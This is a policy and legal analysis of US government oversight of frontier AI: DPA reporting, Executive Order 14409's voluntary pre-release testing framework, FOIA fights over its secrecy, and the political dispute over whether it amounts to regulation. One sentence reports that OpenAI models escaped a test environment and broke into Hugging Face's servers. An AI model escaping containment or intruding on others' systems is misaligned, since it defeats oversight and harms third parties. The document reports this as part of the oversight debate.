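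The remaining question is whether the reports served the purpose of the Act. Biden had cited the DPA without naming a section, but Chilson correctly guessed that he was relying on section 705, which the Commerce Department quoted at length in its September 2024 notice. The section lets the President require reports from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, if he thinks them necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress added that this includes studies of how well American industry can support national defence. The department has long used the section to survey industries, and it presented the AI reports as another such survey. It argued that military aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defence already relied on AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models, how reliable those models were and how well their developers protected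 them.

Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, conceded that section 705 was a plausible basis for the reports. But she objected that the power exists only to help carry out the rest of the Act, so every demand needs a concrete link to national defence. Biden had justified his order partly by citing fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, which have little to do with national defence.

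The department's answer is convincing for some of the reports but strained for others. A count of developers, clusters and planned training runs is close to an ordinary industrial survey. Tests of whether a model can find software flaws are also relevant to defence. A company's tests of whether its model can influence "real or virtual events" seem less useful for measuring industrial capacity, although the department argued that it had to prepare defence suppliers for enemies who might use the models. A court could have upheld most of the reporting duty and struck out the rest.

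Huddleston also worried that once a President claims such a power, later ones with different aims can use it too. The Associated Press reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026 over military use of its models, and that officials threatened to invoke the DPA. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Hegseth probably had in mind a much stronger part of the Act than section 705. But Rozenshtein also thought that Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

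### What the Supreme Court has changed since 2023

When Biden signed his order, courts still followed *Chevron* deference, a 1984 rule under which judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer win by showing that its view of a "study" of industry was reasonable. Under *Loper Bright*, however, Congress can still give officials discretion, and judges then decide only where that discretion ends. Section 705 uses such wording, letting the President ask for what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". The decision would probably have weakened the more remote parts of the reporting duty and left its core intact.

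The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to anything more ambitious. The Court set it out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the government needs clear authorisation from Congress before it exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court has used such reasoning to block a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. Mehra thought that courts might also apply it to Biden's order. She gave no cost figures, but cited possible delays for AI products and the 694 AI bills that state legislatures considered in 2024. A reporting duty for at most 15 companies, at 5,000 hours a year, is far less significant than the policies in those cases, though a power to hold back the AI industry's main products might be comparable.

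The most recent ruling concerns IEEPA, the law behind Biden's cloud provision. Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the Act gives a President no power to impose tariffs. The Act lets him "regulate" imports, but tariffs are taxes, and the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

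The six justices disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine and rejected any exception to it for emergency laws, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on those points. Justice Elena Kagan and two others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Law professor Ronald Levin concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed. All six still refused to find an enormous power in a general word, so an AI order that depended on a similar reading could lose with or without the doctrine.

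The ruling left a President more room in foreign affairs. Roberts accepted that Congress may mean to give the President wide authority there, but he rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to impose them to Congress alone. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. Biden's cloud provision still looks fairly safe, since it dealt with foreign customers and raised no revenue. The majority described the Act's listed powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and a cloud company that rents computers to a foreign AI developer is engaged in such commerce.

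### Could a mandatory review rest on an existing statute?

A mandatory review before release could require a developer to let officials test its model, or to wait for their approval. The law on these two requirements is quite different.

Section 705 might support compulsory testing. It covers inspection of a company's "premises or property" as well as reports, and a government lawyer could argue that a model is property and that testing it is an inspection. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in court. The government would have to tie the tests to national defence, which is easier for hacking ability than for most other risks. Mehra believed that courts would probably defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to help the country guard against foreign adversaries. If so, Trump had a plausible legal basis in June 2026 for making at least some disclosure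 compulsory, and keeping the whole scheme voluntary was partly a choice. But a power to collect information would not let him delay a model's release.

Title I of the DPA, the part that Rozenshtein thought Hegseth had in mind, contains stronger powers. The President can put defence orders at the front of a company's queue, and the government does this regularly. He can also make companies accept contracts, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets. An administration might try to stretch the allocation power to control who receives a new model. Rozenshtein points out that the government has barely used this power since the Korean War, and that courts would be more sceptical the further a demand went beyond priority access to an existing product. By default, Commerce Department rules also let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply,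 which would seem to include an unreleased model. Section 101(b) of the Act also bars the President from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds it scarce and essential to defence, and an AI model that a company wants to sell to everyone is not scarce in any usual sense.

Congress has also removed some of the DPA's harshest powers. Controls on consumer credit ended in 1952 and the power to condemn private property ended in 1953, according to notes in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950). The remaining powers expire unless Congress regularly renews them. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, Congress had extended the Act through September of that year, so any later order would depend on another extension. A bill to rewrite the Act, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*,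 would change who can make some decisions under it.

IEEPA could support limits on foreigners' access to a model if the President declared an emergency over a threat that came mostly from outside the United States. It would be a poor basis for reviewing a model that an American company releases to American customers. Export control law also focuses on foreigners, although a ban on foreign access can take a model off the market altogether. Procurement law lets the government set conditions only for companies that sell to it.

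None of these statutes gives the government a general power to approve models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour restricting the release of dangerous models and propose a system of licences and certificates like those for aircraft and medicines. But even they found that Congress would have to pass a new law first, largely because of the major questions doctrine. That law would face a First Amendment challenge, since requirements to get permission before publishing are normally suspect and courts have not settled how far software counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect that courts would probably allow an approval requirement for AI models if developers had procedural safeguards.

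## The June 2026 order and its unpublished voluntary framework

In Executive Order 14409, Trump invited AI developers to cooperate but did not claim any power to hold back new models. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave officials until 1 August 2026 to produce a classified test for AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers could show models to the government.

### Section 3, step by step

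Section 3(a) required officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a secret set of standard tests, to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Next Web reported that this threshold is classified too, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold. Because section 3 considers only cyber capabilities, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, whereas Biden's 2023 order covered both dangers.

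The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Taken literally, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, and the order doesn't say who applies it to a particular model. Ropes & Gray reads the phrase more broadly, to mean that the NSA also decides whether each model meets the threshold, which is probably what the drafters meant.

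A model can be designated a covered frontier model without its developer's consent, even if the developer stays out of the framework. The NSA needs access to a model to test it, but once the model is on sale, the agency can use it like any other customer. The order attaches no duty or penalty to the designation and offers no way to contest it. Any consequences depend on how agencies use the designation. Trump told Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get access to covered models "where appropriate", and agencies could also consider the designation when they decide what to buy.

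Section 3(b) lists what developers "would be able to" do under the framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan, according to Mondaq. The framework must specify how officials will protect the model and the developer's intellectual property during that time.

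The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public, though news reports usually describe it as 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else gets it, so a public launch could come months after the government first saw the model and still be consistent with the text. The word "other" implies that the government counts itself among the trusted partners.

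Under the last part of section 3(b), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner, set criteria for choosing one, or provide for disagreement between the two sides. The choice matters commercially because a bank or software company with early access can find and fix its own flaws before its competitors can fix theirs.

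The order also doesn't specify what the 30 days are for. It sets no standard for a model to pass and doesn't tell officials what to do if they find a serious problem. Under its text, a developer could learn of the problem and release the model anyway. In July, the Congressional Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It said companies that do join should expect probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results.

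### The disclaimer in section 3(c)

Section 3(c), the disclaimer of any licensing requirement, concerns only what "this section" authorises. Officials could not cite section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but the clause does not forbid one that rests on another law. It also does not apply to the rest of the order, including the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 created, and it leaves officials free to apply pressure short of a requirement.

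Under Section 5(a), nothing in the order may "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to an agency. Section 3(c) is part of the order, so it does not reduce the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department's action against Anthropic ten days after the signing did not contradict the order's text, though it may have contradicted its spirit.

A developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because section 5(c) says the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The developer would have to argue instead that the agency lacked statutory power or had violated the Administrative Procedure Act. The disclaimer in section 3(c) would still help the developer, since government lawyers could hardly argue that section 3 authorised what it disclaims.

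Most modern executive orders end with clauses like these, and two appeals courts have differed over how much the clauses protect an order. In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), unions challenged President George W. Bush's order barring agencies from requiring union agreements on federally funded construction projects. Bush had told agencies to comply "to the extent permitted by law", and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order. The judges reasoned that if a statute prevented an agency from carrying out the order in some case, the order itself required the agency not to. They would not block the whole policy just because an official might someday apply it unlawfully.

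The Ninth Circuit was less trusting in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018). In January 2017 Trump had ordered officials to make "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, ineligible for federal grants, "consistent with law". His lawyers argued that the phrase confined the order to a few grants that already carried such a condition. Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that the order plainly commanded officials to withhold money on terms Congress had not approved, and that a general phrase about obeying the law could not cancel that command. Otherwise, they reasoned, no court could ever review an order that contained such a phrase.

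As written, Executive Order 14409 looks much more like Bush's order. Its main text describes a voluntary scheme, consistent with its disclaimer, so there is no unlawful command to strike down, and a suit against the order itself would probably fail. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would matter later, if an agency told a developer to wait for approval and then cited section 3(c) as proof that waiting was optional. A court following *San Francisco* would judge the instruction by what it required. Neither case is a perfect guide, because both concerned general promises to follow the law, like the one in section 5(b), whereas section 3(c) disclaims a specific power.

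### The testing agreements that came before

The government could already see some models before release through Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the testing office CAISI. In May 2026, a month before Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

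The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) puts the number of CAISI assessments under this system at more than 40 and describes them all as published. The claim that all were published is doubtful, because CAISI tests some models before their developers release them, and the Congressional Research Service found that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. But CAISI did publish some of its findings, which outsiders could use to compare models.

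CAISI seems to have stopped publishing reports within a week of the signing. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo, which relayed the story, described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The text of the order is consistent with that account, since it puts the NSA in charge of the benchmark and gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role.

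The framework also goes further than the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, at least as the Congressional Research Service describes them. Those agreements let officials examine a model, but under section 3(b) officials also have a say in which of a developer's customers get it first.

### A finished framework, kept private

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials met their deadline, and on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. The official said it was not classified, but that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of technology companies and said they would not publish it. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it later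 that month, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended these briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed-source, meaning their developers do not release the weights. The order's test is different. It considers only cyber capability and applies to open and closed models alike, so an open model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still be outside the framework. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

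A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly want to see models as close to launch as possible, and several officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review together. Testing a nearly finished model gives a realistic picture but leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem. Neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who takes part or what the reviews find, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By 10 September, when that report appeared, OpenAI had submitted its new model Astra.

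People across the political spectrum criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson, who had testified against Biden's order, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considered the approach contrary to the rule of law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision disappointing. In September more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter first reported by Semafor. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued in part that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules for frontier AI.

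Some critics sought records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request them from federal agencies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request, and so did Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued four agencies that had produced nothing in response to its requests. California state senator Josh Becker was among those who filed declarations in support, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

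Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the government's silence with the public disclosures that followed a security failure in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident, and outside evaluators their own. Those evaluators still could not tell whether the government's review would catch the same behaviour.

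The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the conversation. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, refused to release anything more, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office attached an index of 30 records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

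| Record | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal and privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs that identify trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

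The index is more informative than the 132 redacted pages. The messages identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, and the government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. Labs seem to send in their customers' names and officials seem to approve some or all of them, which is closer to asking permission than the joint selection in section 3(b). The messages began five weeks before officials finished the framework. The earliest may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which could not legally go to foreign nationals until the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June. But the messages continued until mid-September, when no known law required anyone's clearance.

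Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority. The government pointed only to the draft order, which officials wrote nine days before Trump signed the final version. When Protect Democracy sued, officials had not publicly named a statute authorizing the framework, though a voluntary framework may not need one.

No court ruling on the exemptions had appeared by early November, and the framework was still unpublished in early December.

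### Whether a voluntary scheme can stay secret

FOIA (5 U.S.C. § 552) contains no exemption for voluntary programmes. It requires agencies to publish generally applicable rules and statements of general policy in the Federal Register, and to post online any other policy statements they have adopted. These duties cover policy statements, which bind nobody, so calling the framework voluntary does not remove the duty to publish it. To withhold it, the administration needs either an exemption or a good argument that the framework consists of private arrangements rather than a general policy.

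FOIA's bar on enforcing unpublished rules does not protect anyone who had "actual and timely notice" of the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have seen the framework, so they could not easily rely on that bar, but a start-up that nobody briefed could. Secrecy therefore weakens the government's legal position mainly against smaller developers, and it also discourages them from joining. Semafor found companies worried that firms outside the briefings would not opt in to a scheme they knew so little about.

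The security case for withholding is strongest for the benchmark. A foreign government that knew the tests could learn which hacking skills most worry American officials, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. A list of trusted partners would show hackers where to look for a powerful model that the public cannot yet use, and customer lists are also ordinary commercial secrets. Officials also defended the secrecy by saying the document was still evolving, but this is a weaker reason because agencies routinely revise published policies.

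Protect Democracy says it does not want the benchmark. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the testing method. It adds that the rest of the framework appears to be unclassified, given the official's remark in August and the government's willingness to share it with private companies. But according to the October letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified. They may have classified the framework after August, the official may have spoken imprecisely, or only some passages may be classified. A judge would want to know which, although courts usually defer to the government on what would harm national security.

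The other exemptions look less promising for the framework. Under Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with officials. That seems unlikely to cover a procedure that officials wrote themselves. Exemption 5 protects advice that officials give before a decision, but the administration has called the framework complete and applied it to models. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that the exemption does not let an agency withhold policies it has adopted. The administration also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, but that claim becomes harder to sustain once officials have gone through a document with several companies.

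Even if parts of the framework are exempt, FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. The government maintains that nothing in the seven pages can be separated this way. That is hard to accept for terms such as how a developer joins, whether it can leave, and who settles a dispute over trusted partners. Trump published the outline of the same scheme in June, including the 30-day limit, without any apparent harm. The law probably allows the administration to keep the tests, the threshold and the partners' names secret, but it gives much less support for withholding the terms on which a developer agrees to take part.

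## The political fight over whether the order was regulation

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days after refusing to sign an almost identical draft. His staff had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May 2026, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand. The draft leaked, so outsiders can check how much the argument about regulation changed the text.

### From Mythos to the cancelled signing

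The order began as a response to Anthropic's Mythos model. In April, the company had shared the model with only a few dozen technology and security organisations so that they could repair their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon summoned the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the model, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

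Officials then began to influence who could have access to Mythos, before there was any executive order on the subject. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, and calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for that one model.

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration might require government oversight of models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) relayed the report and described the possible change as a sharp reversal. Two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models should be released only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*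 (2026) describes the retreat that followed. Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, wrote that night that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The next day an unnamed senior official said the White House wanted "partnership" with companies and that only one or two people there were intent on regulation.

Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that by 8 May officials had a draft that did not require government approval. Dislike of regulation may not be the only reason they left this out. In a podcast the same day, *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority for compulsory vetting.

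David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, nearly stopped the order. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, report that Sacks had joined a review of the text that week and that officials expected him to support it. He began raising objections on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff and, in one senior official's words, "derailed it". He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies xAI and Meta build competing models, also spoke to Trump in those hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

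Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Four people also told Cai and colleagues that the postponement was partly because several chief executives could not come at such short notice. Trump's stated reason matches what Sacks had told him that morning, so their call very probably contributed to the postponement, but it is unclear how much it mattered compared with the executives' absence.

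### The draft and the signed order compared

The White House never released the draft, as CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* notes. Cai (2026) published a copy in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* the day after the cancellation, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole text. Apart from small changes of style, the draft differs in two places from the order that the White House published on 2 June.

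| Provision | May draft | Signed order | Related complaint or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Industry officials wanted 14 days |
| Commerce Department's part in section 3 | Officials consult the director of NIST | Officials consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST | Commerce and the intelligence agencies both wanted to control testing |
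| Disclaimer of any licensing requirement | Present | The same, word for word | Sacks feared that review would become mandatory anyway |
| Who determines the threshold for a covered model | Director of the NSA | No change | Too much discretion for one official |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together, with no criteria | No change | Officials could favour some companies |
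| Leadership of the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | No change | Treasury has no obvious expertise |

The disclaimer of any power to block was already in the draft that Trump refused to sign because he thought it could be a "blocker". Some accounts give the impression that the disclaimer was new in June. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* lists it straight after the shorter access period among the ways the order had loosened. The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) treats it as a sign of a lighter touch than in "earlier drafts". That could be true of some version from before 21 May, since Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) mentions a rewrite that added a ban on mandatory licensing.

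Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer", because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases. His argument has some merit, since a company in a 90-day review would ship later than a rival that stayed out, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They also cite Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. But both periods are maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could have offered the government two weeks under either text. A shorter period also doesn't guarantee an earlier public launch, because other trusted partners get access before the public. An industry source had asked Axios whether a developer could let allied governments run their own safety tests during the government's period, and the signed order leaves that open too.

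The change to the Commerce Department's role looks minor, because the consultation still goes through the NIST director. It may reflect the contest over who would test models, which the Washington Post had reported, but nothing links the change to Sacks.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks perhaps "won the battle" of delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the think tank CSIS, drew the opposite conclusion. (Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible.) Cooksey compared the order with the May draft, while CSIS compared it with Hassett's earlier talk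 of licensing, and on those terms both are right. The administration had given up compulsory approval at least 13 days before Sacks called. His call demonstrably delayed the order. It probably also shortened the access period, but that is an inference from the timing, the industry's earlier request and his praise for the result.

### Whether voluntary review would harden into licensing

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had made the case for Sacks's fear two weeks before the cancelled signing. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, starts with China, which began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to generative AI in 2023. He says officials gradually turned a light requirement into a licence by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology.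 He expects similar incentives in Washington, because an official who can hold up a company's revenue can ask for something in return. The first condition might be a safeguard against cyberweapons, but a later administration could ask why a model disagreed with federal policy.

Stout, a scholar at the law and economics centre ICLE, gives American precedents in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*. The paper cites the 1990s export controls on encryption and the Clipper Chip, a government-backed encryption chip that would have let officials read protected messages.

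The Chinese example doesn't quite fit, because registration there was compulsory from the beginning. It shows a light duty becoming heavier rather than a voluntary scheme becoming compulsory. Loesel was also writing about reports that government sign-off would be required. He preferred that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which is close to what Trump signed, except that the order gives the NSA the leading role.

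Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing between the cancellation and the signing, conceded that a voluntary programme could become the template for a mandatory one, but they thought abandoning it would be worse. They argued that officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless". They also argued that after a serious AI cyberattack, a government with no established process would improvise one in a panic. The White House had already restricted Mythos without an order, which supports their point about informal access. thezvi reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, had concluded from that episode that informal decisions can be worse than formal rules because they favour companies with connections.

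I don't think either side's argument defeats the other's.

A formal scheme gives officials a test, trained staff and a routine for asking companies to cooperate, all of which a later president could use. That president would still need a statute to compel anyone, and could seek one even if Trump had never signed this order. By July some critics said that cooperation had already become compulsory, though mainly because of actions the administration took outside the order.

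### "NOT" oversight of all models

The White House responded to the charge of regulation on the day of the signing. It posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and added that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure.

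Much of the text supports this. Section 2 mostly directs agencies to secure government networks, hire specialists and help others find software flaws, and section 4 directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 covers model releases. *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes even the May version of that section as early access for defenders of federal agencies and critical infrastructure. Sacks said he had taken part in discussions that limited the order to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and excluded routine updates.

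The White House was denying something that had been a real possibility, since Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had relayed the New York Times' report of a plan to vet "all new AI models". But the denial is compatible with close oversight of the few most capable models, which are the ones the critics were worried about. The order also doesn't contain Sacks's step-change limit. The NSA's director could set the threshold at the level of Mythos or well below it, and Stout doubts that clear steps exist, because models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually.

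In early May, one official told Politico that coordination before release was also partly meant to let intelligence agencies study and exploit the tools before Russia and China knew about them. The order does not mention this aim, and the plans were still changing when the official spoke, so the remark is weak evidence about the final scheme.

### Discretion for one official

The Cato Institute's first reaction was fairly mild. Its policy analyst Juan Londoño told reporters that the order was "a step in the right direction" and welcomed the fact that it was voluntary. But he worried about the vague basis on which the NSA's director would choose models for scrutiny and the government would help choose trusted partners. He called this much discretion a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, like Anthropic.

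He had reason to pick that example, because in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous lethal attacks and mass surveillance. Kahn also found that the government had not given OpenAI's plans for wider access to GPT-5.5 the same scrutiny as Mythos, although GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute. The remaining gap in capability might justify the difference, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a large part of Londoño's complaint.

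Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, shared the concern about misuse but praised the choice of the NSA for classified testing. One practical reason for that choice, Kahn notes, is that CAISI's experts may lack access to classified information and some of the advanced security skills found elsewhere in government. One person told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had themselves pushed for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The director's duty to consult other officials is a weak check because none of them has a veto.

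Görgen objects that choosing a spy agency removes the safeguards people associate with the FDA, which takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. Londoño came to a similar view after the events of June, arguing in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the resulting process may be worse than an FDA for AI, because the real FDA must at least give technical reasons under procedures that Congress oversees.

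### Too weak

Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", Tech Policy Press reported. Some of Trump's supporters also wanted more oversight. Days before the cancelled signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79% favoured government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but wording alone is unlikely to explain margins that wide.

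The most detailed proposal came from OpenAI, which the rules would cover. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the day of the signing, calls the order "an important step forward" and asks for a law. Under that law, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The evaluations would cover biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and loss of control as well as hacking. Developers would publish the findings and their response. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments".

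OpenAI was therefore asking for a review that would be mandatory, unlike the one in Trump's order, but would not require companies to get a licence, unlike the one in Bannon's plan. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from several AI companies, made the usual objection to mandatory review. He warned that if officials could withhold approval, one company might gain weeks or months on a competitor. This is a serious problem for Bannon's plan but a much smaller one for OpenAI's.

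The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* raises a different objection, that compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI would benefit from both effects. Its proposal limits the burden on small developers by covering only the most capable systems, but a company that helps to set the threshold has an obvious interest in where it falls.

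Only Congress could create the general testing duty these critics wanted, but Trump could have told officials what to do if a test went badly. The day before the cancelled signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft would put off that question. The final order also left it open.

### The "chokepoint state"

The Just Security essay that rejects the choice between regulation and laissez-faire argues that early access to a frontier model could become a chokepoint, especially because the order sets no time limit on that access. The essay borrows the idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states gain power by controlling access to crucial points in economic and information networks. In a "Chokepoint State", the government uses this control to reward allies, punish enemies and set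 rules. The order also has officials design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. The essay notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was already urging companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

The chokepoint argument explains why a company might welcome a scheme that appears only to burden it, which the other positions miss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all praised the order. But a chokepoint needs someone to control it, and the order's text lets a developer decline to join and sell its model to anyone. The essay concedes that the scheme depends entirely on the industry's willing cooperation.

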